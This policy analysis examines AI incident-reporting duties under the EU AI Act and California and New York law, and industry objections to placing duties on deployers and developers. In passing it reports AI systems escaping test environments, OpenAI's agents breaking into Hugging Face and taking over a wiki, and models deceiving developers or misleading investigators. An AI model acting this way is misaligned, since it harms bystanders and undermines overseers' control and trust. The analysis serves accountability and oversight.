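# Industry objections to extending AI incident-reporting duties downstream and across jurisdictions

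## Who must report AI incidents, and to whom

An AI incident-reporting duty is a legal duty to tell a public authority about a defined kind of harmful or dangerous event involving AI. Airlines and medical device makers have long had similar duties, but those for AI are recent. The European Union included several in its 2024 AI Act, California enacted one in September 2025, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the EU aims to detect risks early, hold companies accountable, act quickly and build public trust.

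Much of the resistance from trade groups and AI companies concerns whether businesses that use AI should also have to report incidents, whether a developer should be responsible for what customers do with its model, and whether every jurisdiction should write its own rules.

### From the model to the loan applicant

A bank might score loan applicants with software it bought from a specialist firm, which built the software on a language model that a third company trained. The third company is the model developer. The specialist firm is the system's provider, which the AI Act defines as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated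 text of the Act, contains the definitions of provider and deployer. "Downstream" means further along this chain, towards the applicant.

The roles can shift. A bank that commissions a scoring system and runs it under its own name is itself the provider. Under the Act, the model developer is also a provider, but of a model rather than a system.

Suppose the system starts refusing applicants of one ethnic origin more often than others with the same finances. The bank has the applications, the refusals and the complaints. The specialist firm knows how the system weighs its inputs but may never see the bank's decisions, and the model developer may not know that the bank uses the system.

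Extending reporting duties downstream can mean two different things. It can mean requiring deployers to report, in which case the bank itself would have to notify an authority. It can also mean requiring model developers to report, or answer for, harm that arises when others use their models, in which case the company that trained the model would have to report or answer for the refusals. These put the burden at opposite ends of the supply chain, and a company that objects to one may be content with the other.

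### The duties side by side

Six provisions matter most here. One of them, California's SB 1047, never became law.

| Provision | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; the AI Office for some systems | Immediately on finding a causal link or its reasonable likelihood, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or critical-infrastructure disruption | National rules; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under AI Office supervision | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
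| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident the deployer has identified | Provider first, then importer or distributor and market surveillance authority | Immediately | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
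| California SB 1047 | Developer of a covered model | AI safety incident affecting the model or a derivative the developer controls | Attorney General | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Never (vetoed) |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only | Since 1 January 2026 |
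| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large frontier developers only | From 1 January 2027 |

### The EU's three duties

All three EU duties turn on the "serious incident". An incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

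- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The bank's discriminatory refusals could qualify as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations even without physical injury. The bank's use also falls in the required risk class, high-risk AI. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of this class.

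Article 73 places the main duty on the provider. The 15-day limit starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), so the specialist firm's deadline may depend on when the bank learns of it. The firm may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and before telling the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the provider of a system like this one is already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations.

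The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, directs certain providers to report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. This applies when one company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If the model developer in the example sold the scoring system itself, it would report to the AI Office, but a bank that built its own system would still report to its national authority.

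Article 26(5) also requires deployers to report. A deployer, such as a bank, that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Under the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting duties in Article 73 apply to the deployer, with the necessary changes.

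Upstream, Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". They must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The Act doesn't set a fixed number of days for reporting.

Article 99(4) caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of the provisions it lists, which include the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not Article 73. Member states must therefore set the penalty for a missed Article 73 report in their own law. The 2026 amendment closed this gap for providers under the AI Office by allowing fines at that level for infringing any applicable provision of the Act.

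### What binds companies in the EU now

The 2026 amendment, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk regime. It delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 26(5), in Section 3. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses delayed to 2 December 2027; the date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it was not delayed and took effect on 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on that date unless the amendment had postponed them.

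Most likely, no provider owes an Article 73 report today. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules in Article 6 that determine which systems are high-risk. The amended Article 111 supports this reading. It brings a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed date under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. If this reading is right, the firm behind the bank's system could owe a report in December 2027 at the earliest. The amendment does not make this explicit, however, and a cautious lawyer might well plan for Article 73's formal date.

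The official guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out on 26 September 2025, with comments open until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendment, and no final version appears to have followed.

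That leaves Article 55(1)(c) as the EU duty with practical force. In July 2026, during an in-house cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that the company's agents had taken over. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the wiki episode met the statutory definition and notes that the Commission had not named the article under which OpenAI had filed. By late November the Commission was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies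 had changed their safety and security practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have reached further downstream than any law now in force there. The 2024 bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", which included fine-tuned copies and combinations with other software, posed unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm. The reporting duty was narrower and extended only to derivatives that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

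Newsom convened an expert working group, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53. The Assembly passed it 45 to 7 on 12 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. An earlier version required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the enacted law does not.

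The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) binds only frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) that results in death or bodily injury.
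2. Harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. This means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.
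3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed. None of the four triggers covers the bank's loan refusals, and SB 53 does not require the bank to report, although members of the public may report critical safety incidents through the state's channel. The law also covers some harm caused by a developer's customers. If a customer used a frontier model to build a weapon, the developer would have to report it if the model materially contributed and the casualties passed the threshold.

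The act's civil penalties are capped at $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. They apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

New York's final law is close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident but gives developers much less time to report them. The 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. SB 1047 used the same trigger. The act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone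 else was responsible for the harm. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the penalties, which were $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Whom the trade groups represent

The groups that lobby on these rules represent companies at different points in the AI supply chain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) includes Amazon, Google and Meta, and Chamber of Progress, a US technology policy group, is backed by several large technology companies. Both are close to the model developers and big platforms. BSA, the Software Alliance, represents sellers of business software such as Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP, many of which are in the same position as the specialist firm in the example. DigitalEurope represents national technology associations and large companies,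 including industrial manufacturers. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents employers across all industries, most of whom only use AI. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) represents banks, which are deployers when they buy a system and providers when they build one. A rule that moved reporting work from providers to deployers would reduce the work of many BSA members and increase that of AFME's members.

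## Whether deployers should report and developers answer for others' uses

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* would give deployers only 24 hours to tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident (paragraph 47). If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, it counts as unreachable and its duties pass to the deployer, with the necessary changes (paragraph 48).

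### The bank's first two days

Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning, the compliance team at the bank in the loan example finds that the bank's scoring system gives weight to postcodes and so keeps rejecting people from mostly minority neighbourhoods. The Commission gives almost the same case as an example of a reportable infringement of fundamental rights.

| Time | What happens | Effect under the draft |
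|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The bank identifies the incident | The bank's 24 hours begin |
| Monday, 12:00 | The bank emails the specialist firm that sold it the system | The firm has 24 hours to answer |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The bank's 24 hours end | The bank must by now have told the authority too, and any importer or distributor |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | The firm has not answered | The firm's duties pass to the bank |
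| Day 15 | The outer limit for a provider's report arrives | The bank must have filed that report, if the 15 days run from its own discovery |

The authority already knows by Tuesday noon, so the firm's silence doesn't change who alerts it. The bank inherits the duties that follow, which are to file the full report, investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It would have to respond to the authority within 24 hours. It would also be barred from altering the system before telling the authority, and the Commission's examples of alterations include software updates and modified log files.

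The bank can't do much of this. It can stop using the system, send refusals to human staff and hand over its records, but it can't retrain the system and may be unable to find out why postcodes matter so much. Presumably *mutatis mutandis* reduces the duties to what a deployer can manage, but the Commission did not explain by how much. It also did not say what counts as an answer, so an automatic acknowledgement at 12:01 might be enough. The draft lists only one circumstance in which a provider is unreachable, followed by a placeholder, and the Commission did not address what happens if the firm replies on Wednesday.

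It is also uncertain when the full report is due. In paragraph 38, the Commission counts the 15 days only from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, although Article 73 also mentions the deployer becoming aware. The reference to the deployer makes most sense if the deployer has inherited the duty to report.

### What the banks object to

AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), filed on the last day of the consultation, rejects both paragraphs. AFME does not understand why providers get 15 days and deployers only 24 hours.

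Part of the answer is that providers and deployers send different things. The provider has at most 15 days to send a report that follows an analysis of the cause, whereas the deployer only has to give notice, and a few lines might be enough. But AFME has a point about difficulty. A bank can't call something a serious incident without judging that the system caused the harm, or probably did. Under the Commission's test, the bank has to ask whether the refusals would have happened without the malfunction, which is hard to determine for a company that cannot see inside the system.

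Deployers can also get around the deadline, because the 24 hours begin only when the deployer has "identified" the incident, and the Commission did not define that word. A bank that investigates for three weeks before reaching a firm view may still report on time. The rule is therefore hardest on deployers that reach a view quickly, and a bank that never checks its refusals for bias may never have to report.

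AFME also wanted guidance on when a deployer must take over the provider's duty. This request is hard to dispute, because a company should be able to tell whether it is responsible for investigating someone else's product. AFME added that it was unclear whether the Commission's "large scale" threshold for rights infringements applies to deployers. The answer could determine whether a bank must report wrongly refusing a single applicant.

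AFME's own proposal, that a provider's report should make the deployer's unnecessary, is harder to accommodate. The bank's notice is due on Tuesday morning and the provider may not file for two weeks, so the bank would usually have no provider's report to rely on. The proposal could work only if the deployer's deadline were moved first. It also conflicts with the Act. The Commission can revise the 24-hour deadline, which is its own interpretation, but guidance cannot remove the duty to inform the authorities that Article 26(5) places on deployers.

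AFME made each of these points in about a sentence. The consultation form had tight character limits, which is why Pandit (2025) published an expanded version of the AI Accountability Lab's answers, *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*.

BSA (2025), which represents software sellers, was less specific, asking for "workable expectations for providers and deployers" in the public summary of its filing. Two days later, in *EU: BSA Calls for Smarter, Streamlined AI Incident Oversight* (2025), it called for clear accountability across the AI value chain. BSA did not propose in either statement how providers and deployers should divide the work. It is unclear whether DigitalEurope or CCIA Europe answered the consultation, and their membership is not a reliable indication of their views on paragraphs 47 and 48.

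Banks welcomed the postponement of the high-risk regime, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, but the 24-hour rule is still in the draft.

### The complaint from the developers' side

California's SB 1047 put its duties on model developers. In 2024, CalChamber objected that the bill ignored the value chain, meaning the companies and people between a developer and the eventual use of its model. It warned that developers might be liable for downstream uses they could not control. CalChamber argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm", since no developer could foresee every harmful use, let alone block it.

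This principle has obvious appeal for deliberate misuse. It doesn't help much in the bank's case, where nobody intended to discriminate and the refused applicants would have no one to hold responsible. It is also a principle about liability, and it works poorly for reporting. Someone using a model to build a weapon is not going to notify the Attorney General, so any report would have to come from the developer or another party that happens to notice.

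CalChamber's other argument concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. SB 1047 required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, which is difficult to apply to copies on other people's computers. CalChamber also considered the reporting duty incompatible with open models because it "would require monitoring of all downstream uses and applications".

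The shutdown objection is the stronger of the two. By CalChamber's own account, a developer had to report an incident upon learning of it, or upon learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Because the duty depended on what the developer learned, it did not on its face require monitoring everyone, though a cautious lawyer might still advise monitoring given the size of the penalties. In any case, the version that Newsom vetoed did not require reports on derivatives outside the developer's control.

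In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024) similarly complained that the bill regulated frontier developers "instead of addressing problematic users, or even problematic applications". Its main example was a clause under which a model had a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after third-party experts had fine-tuned the model. It called this "third-party, after-the-fact liability".

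That overstates the clause. The experts it describes modify a model to demonstrate what it can do. The clause defined how rigorously a model had to be tested before its developer could call it safe, and did not by itself make the developer liable for a stranger's crime. But the bill at that stage did pose a real difficulty, because it required the safety determination before training began, when a developer knows little about what the finished model will do, let alone what others could turn it into.

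The letter was brief on open models. Chamber of Progress wanted policy to foster many frontier models, "open and closed alike", and worried mostly that the bill favoured existing models and their derivatives over newcomers. By August the emphasis had shifted. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) quotes a letter in which eight organisations, including NetChoice and TechFreedom, dismissed the catastrophic harms the bill targeted as theoretical and complained of compliance costs and uncertainty over which models were covered. The quoted passage contains nothing about downstream use or open models.

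### Open models and agents

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarised a memo on New York's RAISE Act for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell. They agree with CalChamber that developers of open-weight models have trouble observing incidents, but they see this as a reason for reporting to "span the deployment supply chain", so that the people who run the models report as well.

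Their case rests partly on agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or operating a computer. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and many supported finance and business operations. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a worm (a self-spreading program) that changed its strategy as it moved between devices. The demonstration shows the kind of event that could happen without involving any developer's servers.

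Laws like RAISE can miss such an event in two ways. If training the model took less computation than the statutory threshold, there is no frontier developer to report it. If the model is above the threshold but open-weight, its developer has a duty to report but may never hear about the incident. Matias and Zhang would replace the reliance on computation with criteria that include a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting where someone uses it. They also want cheaper reporting infrastructure, since they think the act gives some actors a reason not to report.

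The premise is sound, and problems are not limited to closed models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. But the published summary of the memo does not include a rule that a deployer could follow. A hospital running an agent and a student running one at home are both in the deployment chain, and the same duty would be either too heavy for the student or too light for the hospital. The EU avoids some of this problem by limiting the deployer's duty to high-risk uses.

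The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override state rules on incident reporting but makes an exception for deployers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If that reading is right, states could lose their reporting rules for developers but still write them for businesses that use AI.

### Who sees the harm and who can explain it

Both complaints assume that a reporting duty should fall on whoever has the information. But the information is usually held by more than one party, and which parties hold it varies from case to case.

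AFME gave two useful examples, although its own point was about duplicate reports. In one, a recruiting system runs on another company's general-purpose model. An update to that model introduces a bias, and the system starts rejecting candidates from a particular group. The employer is best placed to notice that these candidates are missing from its shortlists. The system's provider may trace the problem to the update, but only the model developer can examine what changed.

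In the other case, a bank's internal data feed breaks and passes incomplete information about customers in one region to a credit-scoring system, which then scores them incorrectly. Both the harm and its cause occur at the bank, so the provider could examine its software for weeks and find nothing wrong.

This second case also exposes a gap. In paragraph 14 of the draft, the European Commission excludes incidents due to users' wrong or unexpected use or to their unexpected errors. A provider could argue that a broken data feed is such an error, and a bank could answer that a credit scorer ought to cope with missing data. The customers are equally badly off either way. If the provider alone decides what to report to the authority, it has a motive to decide in its own favour.

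The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a clearer case of one company suffering the harm while another, OpenAI, had the explanation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not reveal that its own models were responsible until five days later, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but had no supplier to notify, because it was a bystander and not a deployer of the models. OpenAI had both trained the models and run them. Even so, Arnold and Llerena doubt that California's or New York's law required it to report, because it is uncertain whether the facts fit the deception trigger.

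A developer's own use of its models therefore does little to support the claim that developers can't know what happens. The claim holds for open weights on other people's machines. It holds less well for a customer like the specialist firm, because the developer may be able to see some of the firm's use, though not that a loan depends on it. Even a developer with full access may struggle to find a cause. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, have incentives to mislead the people investigating an incident, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising the problem.

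### Whether a two-step report would satisfy both sides

The obvious compromise is for the deployer to tell the provider what it has seen, and for the provider to investigate and report to the authority. AFME's members would send one message to a supplier instead of dealing with a regulator, and nobody would expect a provider to find out by itself what happens inside its customers' businesses. The provider would also benefit, because if ten banks each saw a slight anomaly in their refusals, only a firm that heard from all ten could recognise a pattern.

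A pure relay is seriously flawed because the authority learns only what the provider chooses to pass on. The provider may be slow, insolvent or convinced the customer is at fault. The AI Act addresses this by requiring the deployer to inform the authority as well. For the bank, the extra work could be as small as copying the authority into its message to the provider. This is less than AFME asked for, but it removes most of the burden and preserves a record the provider does not control.

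Three changes to the draft would get close to this. The Commission could state that a deployer's notice need contain only what the deployer has observed. It could require nothing more of the deployer once the provider has filed, except answers to questions. And it could give the deployer's notice and the provider's filing a common reference number, similar to the identifiers AFME proposed for linking AI Act reports to data-protection notifications. Arnold and Llerena favour a similar sequence for developers when fast reporting would interfere with containing an incident, with a simple notice first and the details after the event is over or when officials ask for them.

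If the provider cannot be reached, it would make more sense to pass the bank a reduced set of duties: to preserve its own records, stop or limit the harm, and cooperate. The provider could investigate the software later, or the authority could do it instead.

The relay addresses less of the developers' complaint. It would spare them from monitoring every use, because they would act on what others told them, but it would not settle who pays for damage, and liability was CalChamber's main concern. The relay also stops at the system's provider, who reports to the authority under Article 73, whereas in AFME's recruiting example the fault is in the underlying model. The Commission's draft guidance leaves out serious incidents involving general-purpose models, so it contains no procedure for the provider to alert the model developer.

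Open weights shorten the reporting chain further. A company that downloads a model, builds a high-risk system on it and runs that system under its own name is both provider and deployer under the AI Act. It would report directly to the authority, and the model developer might never learn of the incident. California has no equivalent duty for such a company. Bystanders like Hugging Face are outside the reporting chain everywhere, and a voluntary channel is probably the best that a reporting law can offer them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, considers such channels alongside mandatory thresholds.

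### Whether anyone argues both ways

The objections that point to banks' suppliers and those that point to developers' users mostly come from different organisations, so they don't amount to one industry shifting responsibility back and forth. AFME asked for relief for deployers but did not argue that model developers should escape responsibility. Chamber of Progress defended developers and did not discuss what a bank should report. It also says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions, so its letters are weak evidence of what any one company wants. The laws also differ. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes involving the largest models, and someone could consistently oppose it while supporting a duty on banks to report discriminatory software.

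CalChamber comes closest to arguing both ways, which is unsurprising given its mixed membership. In 2024 it wanted responsibility to shift from developers towards users, and it has also put five bills on California businesses' use of AI tools on its list of costly legislation. But its 2024 argument concerned malicious users rather than ordinary businesses, and it could oppose those five bills while accepting a duty on deployers to report incidents. Showing that CalChamber is inconsistent would require evidence that it had opposed such a duty.

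The two sets of requests are compatible, and granting both would leave most of the work to the specialist firm between the model developer and the bank. If that firm's report replaces the bank's, and the developer does not answer for what others build, the firm must investigate harm it did not see in a system built on another company's model.

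## Definitions, deadlines and legal risk

Whichever company has to report must first decide whether an event is serious enough. In its statement of 7 November 2025, BSA warned that if companies had to report "every time an AI model hiccups", the system would become "noisy, costly" and worse at spotting serious incidents. BSA wanted reporting to focus on harms such as material damage to health or safety, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

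### What the Commission counts as an incident

BSA has some grounds for concern. The examples of incidents and malfunctions in paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidance include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, unexpected behaviour and temporary downtime, all of which are common in software.

But the AI Act requires a report only when an incident leads to one of the four listed harms. An hour-long outage of the bank's scoring system on a Sunday is an incident, but nobody has to report it. The Commission shares BSA's worry and, in paragraph 25, describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter against information that authorities don't need. The dispute is about how well that filter works.

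The Commission's causation test is one weak point. An incident counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened without it, and the link can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to make the wrong diagnosis. AFME found it confusing to combine "likely" with "indirect" causation without quantitative criteria. A percentage would be hard to apply, since nobody can say that a doctor had a 60% chance of spotting a tumour unaided. Stating that "likely" means "more likely than not" would address much of the complaint. The Commission seems to intend something close to that, though its sentence is garbled.

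A second problem is that the Act's definition applies the word "serious" to the other three kinds of harm but not to infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. The Commission adds this requirement by interpretation, so that only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" must be reported.

The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident supports this reading. It requires a serious violation of rights, and the Commission tries to follow the OECD's reporting framework. But a court might conclude that lawmakers deliberately left out the word "serious". A company that does not report a small infringement is therefore relying on a reading that a court could reject.

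The Commission also gives no number for "large scale", and its examples are inconsistent. To illustrate indirect causation, it describes a system that wrongly marks one person as unreliable, so that the person is denied a loan. A bank following this example might report a single refusal that it would not report under the large-scale test. AFME asked for objective criteria.

Choosing a reporting threshold would be difficult. Suppose a small lender's system rejects all 15 applicants of one ethnic origin in a year, while a national bank's system wrongly rejects 1% of such applicants, or 3,000 people. A threshold based on the number of people would miss the small lender, and one based on the share of applicants could miss the national bank. The Commission's examples of reportable infringements mostly involve systems that exclude whole categories of people, which suggests that a pattern matters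 more than the number of people affected. But a test based on patterns could miss a biometric error that sends one innocent person to jail.

AFME noted that the Commission does give a figure for property damage, 5% of the purchase price. This is only a minimum. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the loss should "in any case" exceed 5%. For a machine that cost €200,000, the loss should exceed €10,000. Damage of €12,000 that leaves the machine usable would not meet this test, although the Commission lists other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods.

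The figure does little to exclude cheap items. A ruined €40 device has lost all its value and its use, so it meets both parts of the test. Under a footnote elsewhere in the draft, companies should consider the scale and monetary value of harm, which presumably excludes the €40 device, but BSA could fairly ask the Commission to set a minimum in euros.

The clearest case of deliberate over-reporting involves critical infrastructure. The Commission wants an initial report even if a company cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. Some of these reports will cover events that were not serious incidents, but an authority would probably accept false alarms about a power grid or a water supply.

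Neither BSA nor AFME estimated the cost of reporting. Filing may be the smaller part of it, since a company also has to check that the misclassifications it does not report caused no listed harm, and unclear definitions slow that work.

### Repairs before notice

AFME also objected to Article 73's requirement to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that may affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. It argued that responding to an incident generally involves software updates, hardware replacements or configuration changes, which are the Commission's own examples of alterations. It wanted the requirement to cover only changes that "may significantly affect" an investigation.

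The ban is narrower than this objection suggests. A provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. Its first report can be incomplete, so it could send a short message and then install the fix. But if harm is still happening, even a short delay to find the right authority and agree on the wording could matter.

AFME's amendment would let the company whose product is under suspicion decide which changes are significant. A better exception would let a provider stop ongoing harm as soon as it had saved a copy of the system and its logs. This would serve the ban's purpose of protecting evidence without leaving a faulty system running.

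### Vague triggers and missing paperwork

In California, the complaint about definitions began with SB 1047. CalChamber said the bill's reporting rule was vague and would deter open models. The definition of an "AI safety incident" included a model autonomously engaging in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. The bill did not define "unsafe", so developers would have had to guess whether to report.

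This criticism of the drafting was reasonable, because a developer facing penalties tied to the cost of training a model should be able to tell what triggers them. But a broad phrase can cover events that the drafters did not think to list.

SB 53 replaced the broad phrase with a list and drew a different objection. An analyst writing for Chamber of Progress argued that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and predicted a compliance minefield without clear standards, according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025).

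The description of the penalties is largely accurate. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. But every reporting law penalises missing reports. A law that penalised only tangible harm would be a liability law, and CalChamber had attacked SB 1047 over liability a year earlier. Together, the two groups' objections left legislators few options.

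### How SB 53 changed in 2025

In April 2025, SB 53 protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but it contained no incident-reporting duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records no timely opposition. By July, Senator Wiener had added the duty and other requirements for developers.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote two analyses titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The first accompanied a hearing on 16 July and includes amendments that Wiener had accepted. The second, dated 11 September, covers the text as amended on 5 September.

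| | Text of 8 July | Amendments of 16 July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Unchanged | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Unchanged | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
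| Reaching a danger threshold set by the developer | Not reportable | Reportable the first time | Not reportable |
| Casualties for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Recipient of the 15-day report | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
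| Maximum penalty | Unspecified | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on knowledge, danger and repetition | $1 million per violation |

The committee attributes the September changes to opposition concerns. Most of the changes favoured developers, and the narrower reporting triggers probably mattered most. In July, any theft of model weights was reportable, but by September a theft was reportable only if someone died or was hurt, which is too late for an early warning.

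The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the September text also dropped two protections for developers that made honest mistakes. Under the July amendments, an unknowing violation that created no serious danger, such as a late report, carried a maximum penalty of $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct it. The September text still required penalties to reflect the severity of the violation, but it raised the legal maximum for such a late report to $1 million.

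CalChamber, CCIA and the technology trade group TechNet wrote in a joint letter that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. This was one of their better points, and restoring the July tiers would have addressed most of it.

Their complaint about the deadline is weaker. They argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. But SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, and the developer can amend the report later.

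The September register lists five organisations as opposed:

- Business Software Association, presumably BSA
- Chamber of Progress
- Consumer Technology Association
- Los Angeles County Business Federation
- Silicon Valley Leadership Group

CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed the bill unless it was amended, while Anthropic supported it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

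### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face challenges the argument that narrow triggers spare authorities unimportant reports while still catching the incidents that matter. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. Despite that scale, the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

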